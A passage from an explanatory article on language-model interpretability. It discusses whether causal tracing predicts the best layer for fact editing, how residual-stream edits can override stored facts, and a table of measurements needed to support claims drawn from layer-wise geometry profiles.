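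A natural way to check causal tracing is to edit the layer it picks out and see whether the model's answer changes. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, a successful edit doesn't show that stronger localisation makes for better edits, that the edit had to be in that layer, or that another layer wouldn't have worked better. When Hase and colleagues compared layers, they found that causal tracing did not predict which one was best to edit.

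This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. In the example above, we could leave layer 4 alone and change the MLP in layer 9 to add "Rome minus Paris" whenever it detects the Eiffel Tower. The two updates add up to Rome, attention in layer 15 copies Rome, and the model gives the new answer. The old fact is still stored in layer 4, so editing a layer can override a fact even if that layer doesn't store it.

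Later work suggests that many edits do something like this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews tests in which edits that worked on the original prompt became less reliable when testers asked natural questions, let the model answer freely or made many edits in a row. Other tests check whether a change carries over to related facts. If an edit has really changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, for example, the model should also stop describing the tower as overlooking the Seine. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes choosing which layer to edit by analysing gradients.

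None of these experiments measured intrinsic dimension or anisotropy, so Hase and colleagues' result is evidence about causal localisation, not about geometry profiles. It is still a reason for caution, because causal tracing failed to pick the best layer to edit even though it intervenes on the model and tests particular facts. A geometry profile involves no intervention and isn't specific to any fact, so anyone who wants to use one to choose a layer to edit has to show separately that it works.

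The table lists conclusions a reader might draw from a profile with a peak at layer 12 and a low at layer 20, and the measurement needed to support each one.

| Claim | Measurement needed |
|---|---|
| States vary in fewer ways at layer 20 than at layer 12 | ID estimates for the same texts and tokens at several scales, with the variation between samples |
| Layer 20 has lost information about the text | A search for different texts whose states coincide at all positions, at the precision the model runs in |
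| A property is easier to read at layer 12 | The same kind of probe at both layers, scored on new texts and compared with a control task |
| Layer 12 gives the best embeddings for a task | Task scores at every layer, compared with simply choosing a layer at a fixed depth |
| The model uses what layer 12 encodes | Swapping that part of the state and measuring the change in output, with random changes of equal size as a control |
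| The weights of layer 12 store a fact | Removing what those weights add, with the layer's input held fixed, and checking whether later states lose that fact and keep others |
| Layer 12 is the best layer to edit | The same edit at every layer, scored on rephrased questions, related facts and side effects |
| The fall in dimension helps the model | Preventing the fall, during training or afterwards, and measuring performance |
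| One text contains more information than another | The coding length of both texts under the same model |
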